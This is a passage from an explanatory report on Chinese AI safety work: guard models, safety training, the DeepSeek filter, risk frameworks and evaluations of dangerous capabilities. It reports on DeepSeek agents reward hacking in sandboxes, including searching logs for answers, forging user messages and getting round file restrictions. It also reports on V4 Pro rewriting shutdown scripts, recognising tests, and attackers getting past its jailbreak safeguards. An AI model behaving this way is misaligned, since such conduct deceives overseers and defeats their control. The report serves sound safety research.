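|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix household chemicals to make a poisonous gas | 5 | 4 | 4.6 | 1 | −19 |
| Buy a wasp spray and use it at dusk | 3 | −2 | 3.2 | 5 | 15 |
| Refuse to discuss it | −2 | −3 | −1.7 | 1 | 16 |

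The dangerous answer scores higher than the refusal when λ, the weight of the penalty on harm, is small, and the refusal scores higher when λ is very large. The model is unlikely to keep refusing everything, because a model that always refuses is well below the harm limit and training would lower λ again.

Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of the method to Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. In human evaluations, the share of harmful answers fell from about 53% to 2.5%. Alpaca had almost no safety training to begin with, so a current model would gain much less.

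One weakness of the limit is that it applies to an average. In the wasp example, a model that recommended the poisonous gas a third of the time and the spray otherwise would have an average cost of zero. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) addresses this kind of problem by applying the limit to each prompt, so that very safe answers to some questions can't make up for harmful answers to others. Safe RLHF also gives no formal guarantee that the finished model will stay within the limit, so Chittepu and colleagues added a statistical test in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025).

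Other researchers have extended the idea. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies it to models that also take images. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model is writing. The idea has been widely adopted, but only in research.

The Peking University data has had a more direct effect on industry. Alibaba tests its guard models on BeaverTails and the later SafeRLHF dataset.

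### Qwen3Guard

Alibaba's Qwen team describes its guard models, Qwen3Guard, in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). Anyone can download the models, which have 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Alibaba had already published an account of its alignment measures, red teaming and content screening tools, according to *AI Safety in China #20*.

People disagree about what is unsafe. A children's learning app and a crime writer's assistant, for example, need different rules on violence, but most guard models offer only the labels "safe" and "unsafe". To address this, the Qwen team gave Qwen3Guard a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context. Developers can treat this content as unsafe by using strict mode or as safe by using loose mode.

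The training set has 1.19 million examples, about 27% of them in Chinese and 22% in English. The team wrote some prompts in harmful and harmless versions with nearly the same wording, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, so that the guard wouldn't learn to react to the word "make". The team got many of the unsafe answers from base models, because models with safety training rarely produce them. Several Qwen models then voted on the labels.

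Few examples were labelled as controversial, so the team found more by looking for disagreement:

1. It split the data into two halves.
2. On the first half, it trained two guards with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, which made one stricter than the other.
3. Both guards labelled the second half, and the team marked an example as controversial when they disagreed.
4. It then swapped the halves and repeated the process.

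"Controversial" therefore means an example is close to the boundary between two versions of the same classifier. This is a reasonable stand-in for human disagreement, but it doesn't measure what people in different countries or professions find acceptable.

#### How well it works

The team measured performance with F1, here on a scale from 0 to 100. Its averages use whichever mode did better on each benchmark. For English prompts, this gives the 8-billion-parameter model 90.0, ahead of every competitor. But a developer has to choose a mode before knowing the right answers. These are the averages if the mode stays fixed:

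| Test | Strict mode | Loose mode | Best other guard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts (7 benchmarks) | 86.2 | 86.3 | 87.0 |
| English answers (7) | 83.6 | 82.4 | 79.9 |
| Chinese prompts (3) | 81.5 | 78.6 | 68.4 |
| Chinese answers (4) | 85.9 | 85.3 | 63.0 |
| Prompts in 40 languages (1) | 85.0 | 48.8 | 80.9 |

With a fixed mode, Qwen3Guard scores slightly below PolyGuard, an outside model built on Qwen, on English prompts, but it still leads on English answers and on everything in Chinese. Developers who know their own policy would probably pick the mode that suits it, so real performance may be closer to the published averages than the fixed-mode scores in this table are.

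Much of Qwen3Guard's lead in Chinese comes from political content. One of the Chinese benchmarks is Alibaba's own collection of politically sensitive material, with 1,412 prompts and 4,038 answers. On those prompts, Qwen3Guard scored 88.6 in strict mode, PolyGuard 48.3 and Meta's LlamaGuard 3 19.8. On the other two sets of Chinese prompts, Qwen3Guard in strict mode and PolyGuard scored almost the same, at 78.0 and 78.5.

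The foreign models were probably never trained to flag this material, so their low scores reflect a difference in policy more than in skill. Alibaba's written policy limits the political category to deliberate falsehoods about governments, history or public figures. The political risks in the national standard are broader and include subversion and separatism. Still, a guard that detects political content is useful to a company that has to pass the filing assessment, and a Western company would have little reason to build one. The other categories, such as self-harm, personal data and copyright, would be useful almost anywhere.

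Alibaba advertises Qwen3Guard as supporting 119 languages and dialects, but the broadest test covers 40, and the team translated its training data into only 15 additional languages. For the rest, Qwen3Guard relies on the language ability of the underlying Qwen3 model. This seems to work fairly well in strict mode, which averaged 83.9 on the 30 less common languages in the test. Loose mode averaged only 43.9, so developers working in those languages have reason to be wary of it.

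#### Judging an answer before it is finished

The scores above are for Generative Qwen3Guard, which reads a whole prompt or answer and then writes a label for it. Chatbots usually display an answer while they are still writing it, so a company that checks only finished answers must either keep the user waiting or delete text the user may already have read.

Stream Qwen3Guard checks each token as the main model produces it. It uses the same three labels, and software can stop the answer as soon as a token is labelled unsafe. The Qwen team reports only a modest loss of accuracy compared with the generative version.

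Some loss is hard to avoid because the start of a sentence can be misleading. "The quickest way to kill" might continue with "weeds". A guard that stops the answer there will block harmless gardening advice, while one that waits will let through a few more words when the answer is harmful. *Kelp* (2025) proposes another streaming guard that detects risk from the main model's changing internal states, which brings guard models closer to interpretability.

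#### Using the guard as a teacher

The Qwen team also used Qwen3Guard to train a chatbot, Qwen3-4B. In the first version of the experiment, the reward was 1 if Qwen3Guard classified both the chatbot's reasoning and its answer as safe, and 0 otherwise. The chatbot quickly learned to refuse nearly everything.

The second version added a helpfulness score from another model. An unsafe answer could score no more than −10, and a refusal no more than −5. A safe answer with a helpfulness score of 3 would keep that score, while an unsafe answer with a helpfulness score of 6 would drop to −10. This is the same trade-off as in Safe RLHF, except that the penalties stay fixed during training.

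The researchers tested the chatbot on prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection that includes disguised harmful requests. To avoid letting Qwen3Guard grade its own student, they used two other judges. These are the results, in per cent, with the chatbot's reasoning mode switched on:

| Version | Safe, according to WildGuard | Safe, according to a larger Qwen model | Requests refused | Difficult science questions |
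|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-4B | 59.0 | 43.8 | 6.5 | 55.9 |
| Rewarded for safety only | 100.0 | 99.7 | 95.2 | 53.1 |
| Rewarded for safety and helpfulness | 97.4 | 83.4 | 6.2 | 51.2 |

The combined reward made the model much safer without making it refuse more. The size of the improvement depends on which judge rated the answers, and the stricter judge still rated about one in six unsafe. The model's score on science questions fell by nearly five points, a meaningful decline, although the Qwen team describes general ability as well preserved. Quality scores for its general chat answers rose slightly.

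This experiment produced a named model, Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, so it is evidence that Alibaba has used this method in its own training. It doesn't show whether Alibaba trained its larger, more popular models the same way.

Outsiders have also adopted Qwen3Guard. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, uses the 8-billion-parameter version. The choice makes sense, because Qwen3Guard scored 88.4 on Arabic prompts in strict mode, while LlamaGuard 3 scored 46.6. Concordia AI reports that TC260 has included AI safety guardrails among its priorities for 2026, so demand for such tools may grow in China.

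### What DeepSeek's filter does for R1

DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. In September it published a paper on the model in *Nature*, with supplementary material that compares R1 with and without the "risk control system" used in DeepSeek's hosted service. Few developers have measured so directly how much protection users lose by downloading a model instead of using the company's app.

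The system first compares the user's message with a list of keywords. If there is a match, it sends the whole exchange and a list of safety standards to another DeepSeek model, V3, which decides whether the service should retract the answer. This takes less compute than checking every conversation, but V3 never checks harmful requests that contain none of the keywords.

DeepSeek's standards cover violence, drugs and cybercrime, but also answers that cause panic by predicting earthquakes, advice on getting around network restrictions, and false promises that the chatbot will send an email or transfer money. Some of the standards help DeepSeek comply with China's content rules, and others protect users from a bad product.

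To test the system, DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of risk and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged each response as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and agreed with human judges more than 95% of the time in a sample. DeepSeek then combined the questions with 2,232 jailbreak templates, which are pieces of text meant to trick a model into answering. The results are in per cent:

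| Model | Unsafe | Refused | Unsafe with jailbreak | Refused with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2 | 5.6 | 85.9 | 1.9 |
| R1 with filter | 8.5 | 27.3 | 4.3 | 87.3 |
| V3 alone | 17.6 | 8.1 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| V3 with filter | 5.3 | 25.4 | 2.3 | 46.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 13.8 | 5.4 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 17.1 | 30.4 | 57.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 3.6 | 26.2 | 21.9 |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0 | 50.4 | 12.1 | 79.8 |

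Without the filter, R1 did worse than every other model in the table, but with it R1 looked like one of the safest. Jailbreaks also worked on unfiltered R1 far more often than on V3, which DeepSeek trained from the same base model. Strangely, the filtered version gave fewer unsafe answers when the questions came with a jailbreak, perhaps because the jailbreak text contained words on the keyword list.

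The filter made R1 safer by making the service refuse more often. On the ordinary questions, unsafe answers fell by 16.7 percentage points and refusals rose by 21.7, so the share of answers that were both safe and informative fell from 69.2% to 64.2%. DeepSeek ranks a refusal below a safe answer but above an unsafe one. That ranking seems right for a question about explosives but less so for one about marriage ethics, which the test also covers.

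About three quarters of the unfiltered R1 model's answers were free of unsafe content, while the national standard requires 90% before any filtering. This suggests that a model can depend heavily on its filter. It doesn't mean that R1 would have failed a filing assessment, because DeepSeek's questions are different from those used in one.

DeepSeek also ran six public benchmarks. R1 averaged 95.0 with the filter and 85.9 without it. The whole difference came from HarmBench, where the score fell from 89.3 to 35.0 without the filter. DeepSeek attributes R1's weakness there mainly to copyright. For example, the model didn't refuse to write out the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World".

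Like the filing assessment, these tests measure what R1 is willing to write, not what it is capable of.

DeepSeek recommends that anyone who runs R1 as a service add a similar system. It published its review prompt, so other developers can copy much of the design, but a malicious user who runs the model won't add these checks. Some researchers have instead tried to make the R1 models themselves safer with more safety training. On a Chinese benchmark, the retrained models refused about 18% more of the questions they were supposed to refuse, but harmful answers fell by only about 1.5%. Built-in protection was still weak a year later. In *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 98–100% of attempts.

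### Shanghai AI Laboratory's SafeWork-R1

Shanghai AI Laboratory tried to build more of the safety into the model. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model for text and images, and a training process called SafeLadder. The laboratory started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B and trained it in stages:

1. The model learns to reason at length from worked examples.
2. Reinforcement learning then trains it on safety, values, knowledge and general ability together.
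3. A further round teaches it to reason more briefly, because the laboratory found that efficient reasoning also improves safety.
4. In the last stage, it learns to consult outside sources as it works through a problem.

During reinforcement learning, SafeLadder uses separate verifiers to score answers for safety, values and accuracy. It can therefore reward a model for being honest about what it doesn't know as well as for refusing a dangerous request. Safe RLHF uses a single harm score for all kinds of harm.

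The laboratory reports that the model scored on average about 46% higher than the original Qwen model on safety benchmarks, without losing general ability. It presents this as support for its "AI-45° Law", the idea that safety and capability should advance together, like a 45-degree line on a graph.

Safety and capability scores both rose during training, but the angle of the line has no fixed meaning because the two have no common unit. Different benchmarks could make the line steeper or flatter. The result better supports a more modest claim, that safety training doesn't have to make a model less capable. This matters because the small Qwen model trained with Qwen3Guard lost nearly five points on science questions.

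Of these training methods, SafeWork-R1 is the closest to the concerns about frontier risks, at least in its aims. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, chairs TC260's working group on AI safety and used its first meeting to call for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". The training mostly rewards safe and accurate answers, which is useful against misuse but gives little evidence of how a highly capable agent would behave with nobody watching. The laboratory has also applied the process to models based on DeepSeek's models and on its own InternVL, but these experiments don't show that the companies behind the original models have adopted the method.

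### How DeepSeek's agents cheated in training

DeepSeek's newest safety work began with the problem that its agents sometimes pass a check without doing the work, which is called reward hacking. The agents learn by attempting tasks, such as fixing a program, in an isolated computing environment called a sandbox, where software checks the result and gives a reward.

Training reinforces cheating if nobody notices it. Suppose a model attempts a difficult task eight times. Seven attempts fail honestly and get a reward of 0, while one copies a leaked answer and gets 1. DeepSeek's recent training subtracts the group's average reward, here 0.125, from each reward. The cheating attempt ends up with +0.875 and each honest one with −0.125, so the model learns to cheat.

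*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents in DeepSeek's own sandboxes searched log files for leftover answers and tried to forge messages from the user. Some looked for a finished solution online, for example by installing a newer version of the software they were supposed to improve. After DeepSeek restricted access to certain files, one agent tried to reach them through a low-level function of the file system. The attempt damaged the file system and forced it to shut down. A single unit of the sandbox system runs about three million sessions a day.

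Other failures were accidents. One agent ran a command that printed text endlessly and filled tens of gigabytes of storage. Another was supposed to attack a separate test machine but ran the attack in its own sandbox and crashed it.

The company has several defences:

- **Preparing tasks.** The agents that build a task and the agents that attempt it use separate accounts, and DeepSeek removes leftover data that might contain the answer. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on one of the company's latest models, another agent inspects coding tasks and trial attempts for "hackability risks", and a repair agent fixes the faults.
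- **Limiting access.** Software blocks protected files and internal communication channels, even for an agent with full administrator rights inside its sandbox. Each task also has its own list of permitted websites and services.
- **Counting damage as failure.** If an agent crashes its environment, the attempt counts as failed, so training discourages the behaviour.

Access controls remove the reward for cheating, but they don't necessarily teach a model not to try. An agent can look for a leaked answer, find the way blocked, then solve the task properly and still earn full marks. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that final results alone can't reveal such attempts, so they also want to observe what agents do while they work.

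DeepSeek doesn't claim to have solved reward hacking. DSec's controls address only part of the problem, and they can't stop an agent from triggering an operating system fault. DeepSeek measured how much DSec improves speed and memory use, but not how much its controls reduce cheating. The V4.1-Flash report describes attempted reward hacking as frequent without giving a rate.

Some outside evidence suggests that such controls can help. Researchers in one set of experiments made test environments harder to exploit, and the rate of cheating fell by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of about 88%, with no loss of correct answers. They also found much more reward hacking in R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning, than in DeepSeek-V3, which shares the same base model.

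A model may still cheat after its developer has tightened the training environment. DSec has supported DeepSeek's training from V3.2 to V4.1, including V4 Pro, the main subject of the Alignment Forum study *why do models task game*. In one of the study's tests, the agent has to make a chart load quickly without spoiling its appearance. It can cheat by declaring the work ready for review after meeting only one of these requirements. A sandbox can't block that kind of cheating, because the agent doesn't need to break into anything.

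DeepSeek's main motive for preventing cheating is product quality, since a model that learns to cheat doesn't learn to program. But the same behaviour matters for loss of control. TC260's latest framework includes the case of a model that broke out of its test environment to raise its score, and DeepSeek's agents were also trying to get around restrictions to earn a reward. AI Safety in China covered the research as safety news, while the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI mostly treated it as a story about computing infrastructure. QbitAI's reporter concluded in *DeepSeek's New Paper Reveals How It Trains Agents* (2026) that the opponent to guard against is the agent being trained. But the article made the endless printing sound deliberate by describing it as something an agent did after discovering that its output was recorded, whereas Huang and colleagues list it among ordinary commands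 and mistakes.

This is the clearest case among the methods here of a Chinese lab using a safety tool in its main training runs, because DeepSeek names the models and describes the system in production. Adoption outside DeepSeek is harder to find. DeepSeek has released parts of DSec's storage software, but these don't include the access rules. The rules use standard Linux security features, so another lab could still build something similar from the published description.

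## Who tests Chinese models for dangerous capabilities, and what have they found?

A few organisations test Chinese models for dangerous capabilities, which China's filing tests don't measure. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have published results on dozens of models, and the US government tests Chinese models too. Concordia AI says CAICT's updated benchmark also covers deception and loss of control.

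### How a test result becomes a zone

In 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a procedure for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. The project's web page, AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, divides the risks into four domains by the source of the threat. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

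| Domain | Source of the threat | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Malicious people outside the company | A criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's network |
| Loss of control | The model's own tendency to undermine control | An agent disables the program that would shut it down |
| Accidents | Human error or the model's misjudgement | A model that helps run a power grid misreads a sensor |
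| Systemic risks | A mismatch between the technology and society's institutions | Thousands of trading agents react to a rumour in the same way |

Under the framework, an evaluator judges a risk by asking where people will use the model (the deployment environment), who or what could cause harm with it (the threat source), and which of its abilities would make the harm possible (the enabling capability). For example, a model that can spot mistakes in a virus experiment is a bigger risk if anyone can download it than if one vaccine company runs it for its own staff.

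The evaluator then compares the model with red lines and yellow lines. A red line marks an outcome that nobody should accept. A yellow line is a concrete scenario that could lead to such an outcome, and it serves as an early warning.

Suppose the red line for cyberattacks is breaking into a well-defended company without help, and the yellow line is helping a beginner exploit known flaws. Testers try the model on isolated practice networks. If it can do neither, it is in the green zone, and the developer can release it normally and keep monitoring it. If it can help the beginner but can't break in alone, it is in the yellow zone and needs stronger safeguards and controls on its use. If it can do both, it is in the red zone, and the developer should suspend development, release or both until the risk is lower.

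A model gets a separate zone for each risk, so it can be green for cyberattacks and yellow for manipulation.

Version 2.0 of the framework has six stages, from identifying risks to governing the whole process. It sets red lines for cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that several of Version 2.0's yellow-zone safeguards, such as checking customers' identities, work only on a hosted model.

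Concordia AI and Zhipu wrote a document that adapts version 2.0 to open-weight models. They recommend that developers judge a model by what a skilled and well-funded group could get it to do after further training. The warning lines should therefore be lower than for a hosted model with the same abilities. In the yellow zone, the developer should release the model in stages or only to approved users. If a released model turns out to belong in the red zone, nobody can recall it, and society has to defend itself in other ways.

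Tse and colleagues also consider how well a society could withstand the harm, such as whether DNA synthesis companies screen their orders. The same model could then be acceptable in a well-prepared society but not in a less prepared one. This is difficult to apply to a model that people everywhere can download, because the least prepared country gets it at the same time as the best prepared.

The document recommends an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each factor. This is sensible because no formula could weigh a model's skill in chemistry against a country's hospitals. But two careful evaluators could then choose different zones from the same scores.

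### Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests

The laboratory first applied the framework in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which covers 18 models available by July 2025. Eight were Chinese, two from DeepSeek and six from Alibaba. The others came from Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

The laboratory first measured the models' general ability so that it could see how risk changed as models improved. It used OpenCompass, its open-source testing software, to test coding, reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and the ability to follow instructions. OpenCompass prepares the data, runs the model and calculates the scores the same way each time, so results from different models are comparable. The laboratory reused scores from the OpenCompass leaderboard where they existed and ran the missing tests itself.

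General scores can hide differences that matter for risk, and a high OpenCompass score in mathematics is not evidence that a model is dangerous. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini both solved 86.7% of a set of competition mathematics problems. GAIA, which requires a model to use tools to answer questions in several steps, resembles an attack on a computer network more than competition mathematics does. On GAIA, o4-mini scored 61.2%, R1 scored 50.3%, and DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length before answering, scored only 20%.

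The laboratory then tested seven areas of risk:

| Area | What the tests involved | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Security puzzles and complete practice attacks | All models green |
| Biology and chemistry | Hazardous knowledge, refusals and finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | Yellow not ruled out for most |
| Manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models | Most yellow |
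| Deception | Lying under pressure, or deliberately doing badly in a test | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing to pursue the developer's goal while pursuing another | All green |
| Self-replication | Copying the model and its software to another machine | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several agents committing fraud together | No zone |

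The laboratory did not assign collusion a risk zone because the risk depends on both a model's capabilities and the society around the agents. It also found that newer models tended to score lower on safety for cyberattacks, manipulation and collusion.

The biology and chemistry result is the hardest to interpret, because a model may contain a great deal of information about dangerous microbes without being much help to someone trying to grow one. The laboratory said that before it could claim more, it would need detailed threat modelling, which means working out how an attacker would proceed and where a model would help.

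Western developers have treated a similar uncertainty as a reason to add safeguards before release, but here it had no visible effect. Thirteen of the 18 models had open weights that people could already download, so the framework's prescription for the yellow zone, "controlled deployment", was no longer possible for them. The laboratory's warning was about other organisations' models, and only those organisations could have acted on it, before they released the weights.

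#### The 2026 update

In February 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues tested 13 newer models for version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* and made the tests harder in five of the seven areas. Eight of the models were Chinese, from Moonshot, ByteDance, MiniMax, Zhipu, Tencent and Alibaba. None were from DeepSeek.

The researchers added 17 complex cyberattack scenarios, bringing the total to 32 practice environments. In the separate security puzzles, models quickly solved easy and medium tasks but consistently failed those that needed long planning or difficult analysis of unfamiliar software. They tended to succeed on the first attempt or not at all, because they were bad at working out what had gone wrong. This limitation may not last long, since getting better at diagnosing errors would also make a model a better programmer, which every developer is working towards.

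Another experiment is relevant to people who adapt Chinese models. The researchers trained models on data in which a small share of the examples was flawed, then tested their honesty on unrelated subjects. Flaws in 1–5% of the examples were enough to make the models more dishonest on those subjects, and reducing the share helped only slightly. A company that fine-tunes an open model on its customer emails could therefore make the model less honest without intending to.

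The new version also tests remedies, including a training method that cut the measured change in models' opinions by up to 62% when other models tried to persuade them. The method protects a model, such as a shopping agent dealing with a dishonest seller's agent, from being manipulated. This result doesn't show that the method would make a model less manipulative towards people.

Safety problems were harder to fix in agents that can store memories and build their own tools. Some of these agents learned unsafe shortcuts from experience, and written safety reminders gave only superficial protection. But agents that took part in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, did not seem to become less safe.

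Other groups can run many of these tests. The laboratory has released DeepSafe, a toolkit with more than 25 data sets, and DeepScan, which is meant to diagnose the causes of a model's failures. AI45Lab presents the two as a single process, from evaluation to diagnosis.

### Concordia AI's risk indices

Concordia AI set up the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform to repeat its tests, because a report on 18 models is out of date within months. The first edition, for the third quarter of 2025, covered 15 developers from China and elsewhere. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes the results for cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control.

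In each area, a model gets a capability score from tests of dangerous knowledge and skills. It also gets a safety score from tests that measure, for example, how often it refuses harmful requests, how well it resists jailbreaks and whether it is honest. The risk index combines the two scores, so it is high for a capable model with weak safeguards but can be low for even a very capable model if its safeguards are strong.

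A simple formula shows how this works, although it isn't Concordia AI's own:

risk = capability × (1 − safety / 100)

Suppose model A scores 60 for capability and 90 for safety, model B scores 50 and 60, and model C scores 45 and 70. Their risk scores are 6, 20 and 13.5, so A is the most capable and the least risky. If A's developer released the weights and someone removed its safeguards, its safety score might fall to 10, which would raise its risk score to 54, the highest of the three. An index for an open-weight model therefore describes only the version that the evaluator tested.

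Concordia AI also draws a "risk Pareto frontier", which avoids deciding how much safety offsets a given amount of capability. A model is on the frontier unless another model is both more capable and less safe. In the example, A and B are on the frontier, but C is off it because B is more capable and less safe. Most of the real models on the frontier in 2025 were reasoning models, which were much more capable than other models but about equally safe.

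#### The first results

Over the year, the highest index recorded so far rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. This figure is a running maximum, so it can never fall, and a single high-risk model can raise it even if most other models get safer.

The indices for individual companies varied more. Those for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low throughout. For DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models, the indices for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry rose early and then fell. The biology index rose steeply for Tencent's Hunyuan, and the loss-of-control index rose sharply for Grok, from the American company xAI. A company's nationality was therefore a poor predictor of its trend. Open and closed models were similar in capability and safety overall, although the most capable models were mostly closed.

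The capability tests showed fast progress. The best score on a test of exploiting software flaws went from 55.4 to 91.7 in a year. Four models beat human experts at finding mistakes in biological procedures. The safety tests were less encouraging:

| Test | Strong results | Weak results |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful biology questions (SciKnowEval) | 40% of models refused more than 80% | 35% refused fewer than 50% |
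| Refusing harmful biology questions (SOSBench-Bio) | 15% refused more than 80% | 35% refused fewer than 20% |
| Refusing harmful chemistry questions (SOSBench-Chem) | 30% refused more than 80% | 25% refused fewer than 40% |
| Resisting 31 kinds of jailbreak (StrongReject) | 40% scored above 80 | 20% scored below 60 |
| Honesty (MASK) | Four models scored above 80 | 30% scored below 50 |

The first two rows cover the same subject but give quite different impressions, so the choice of benchmark affects how safe the industry looks. This is less of a problem for tracking trends than for making a one-time judgment, because the same tests are repeated each quarter.

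#### What changed in 2026

According to AI Safety in China's announcement in May, the report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse had improved, while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

One likely reason is that misuse is easier to train against than loss of control. A developer can train a model to refuse a long list of dangerous requests, and Chinese regulators already require refusal tests, though mostly on other subjects. Nobody can write a similar list for loss of control, because the behaviour may appear only when an agent is hours into a task and meets an obstacle. DeepSeek had this kind of problem with agents that looked for leaked answers.

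Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference on 19 July 2026. Three weeks later, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Part of the rise could come from the new version if its methods changed, so comparing an August index directly with one from 2025 could be misleading. But the threshold crossings fit the rapid growth in capability that the first edition had already measured.

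### The assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The platform compares many models briefly. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, published in late November 2026, examines one model much more closely. "0813" refers to the model's 13 August version.

DeepSeek, which also has its own systemic risk policy, commissioned Concordia AI's work and paid a fee that was agreed in advance and did not depend on the results. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests and interpreted the findings, which DeepSeek had no right to review, change or block. DeepSeek did not respond to the *South China Morning Post*'s request for comment, according to Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*.

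Concordia AI compared the August version with the April version and with three competitors: Zhipu's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests covered the five areas for which version 2.0 of the framework has red lines.

| Area | Findings for V4 Pro 0813 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Can help people find and exploit software flaws, but can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
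| Biology | Beats human baselines on some benchmarks; may help users fix problems in the laboratory and interpret DNA and protein sequences |
| Chemistry | Knows a lot, but less about hazardous compounds than the strongest model in the comparison |
| Manipulation | Covert attempts are easier to spot than the April version's; avoids harmful persuasion more often than before, but less than the competitors |
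| Loss of control | Has limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act in secret for long periods |

In all five areas, the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed model and the best open one. That limits how much extra danger its release created, since an attacker could already download something more capable. Tse and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison but warn that small increases in risk can add up over many releases, even if each looks acceptable by itself. The model could also still be dangerous, since it already exceeds human baselines on some biological tasks.

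#### With and without guardrails

To avoid being turned off, the model rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases when tested without guardrails and in 12% with them.

This is a large improvement, but guardrails can block an action without changing the model's tendency to attempt it. Even 12% would be far too high for an agent that runs a factory or moves money. The other findings suggest that an immediate disaster is unlikely, because a model that resists shutdown but can't copy itself or hide for long is still fairly easy to stop. More capable successors with the same tendency would be harder to stop.

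Concordia AI also had attackers try to get around the model's safeguards, adapting their approach over time. Safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails raised the scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology, so in at least one area they probably made up for less than half of the loss.

The August version was still much safer than its predecessor. In May, Struppek and colleagues at the US group FAR.AI stress-tested V4 Pro, and its built-in safeguards failed almost completely. The two studies used different attacks and different scores, so their numbers can't be used to measure how much DeepSeek improved. Both found that a determined attacker could get past the safeguards built into the weights.

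The results without guardrails are the relevant ones for people who download V4 Pro. Concordia AI's framework for open weights, by Tse and colleagues, leaves out loss of control because they found no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes that risk worse. But in the same month, Concordia AI reported that a model rewrote shutdown scripts more than three times as often without guardrails as with them. One result about one model doesn't settle whether releasing weights increases the risk, but Tse and colleagues say this sort of evidence would lead them to add it to the framework.

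#### A model that knew it was being tested

Concordia AI read the test records for signs that the scores were misleading. It looked for refusals, because a model that refuses a dangerous task can appear incapable of it. It found that the model sometimes searched for the answers directly or exploited weaknesses in the test environment, which can make a model look more skilled than it is. DeepSeek's agents had behaved in much the same way in training. Few of the tests contained a shortcut that worked.

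A bigger problem was that the model often recognised it was being tested, especially on two well-known test sets, Agentic-Misalignment and Shutdown-Resistance. Concordia AI advises caution about those results.

For the same reason, the 40% figure could be too low or too high. A model that recognises a test might behave well to make a good impression, then resist shutdown more often in real use. Or it might treat the script as a puzzle with nothing at stake and resist less often in real use. The difference between 40% and 12% is easier to trust than either number, because the model could have recognised the test with or without guardrails. More realistic tests would help, as would interpretability tools that could show whether awareness of being tested affected the model's decisions. Concordia AI couldn't use such tools because it tested the model only through an online interface (API), which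 gave no access to the model's activations.

### American tests of the same model

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested the April version of V4 Pro the month it was released. CAISI (2026) judged it the most capable Chinese model the centre had evaluated, and about eight months behind the American frontier.

CAISI arrived at that figure with a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

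p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, which lets it compare models even if they didn't attempt exactly the same tasks. It then converts the abilities to a scale on which every additional 200 points triples the odds of success.

V4 Pro scored about 800 on this scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260. That 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12.5 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

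The part of CAISI's evaluation closest to a test of dangerous capabilities was a set of 285 difficult security puzzles. V4 Pro solved an estimated 32%, the same as the small and cheap GPT-5.4 mini, while Anthropic's Opus 4.6 solved 46% and GPT-5.5 solved 71%. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score from only some of the puzzles, so it is less certain than the others. The score is broadly consistent with Concordia AI's later finding that the August version could help an attacker but not replace one.

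DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI thought it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. Both can be accurate, because the two organisations chose different tests. On a public set of difficult science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On CAISI's private test of translating software between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Developers can't train on questions they have never seen, so private tests are usually a better guide to how a model will perform on new tasks.

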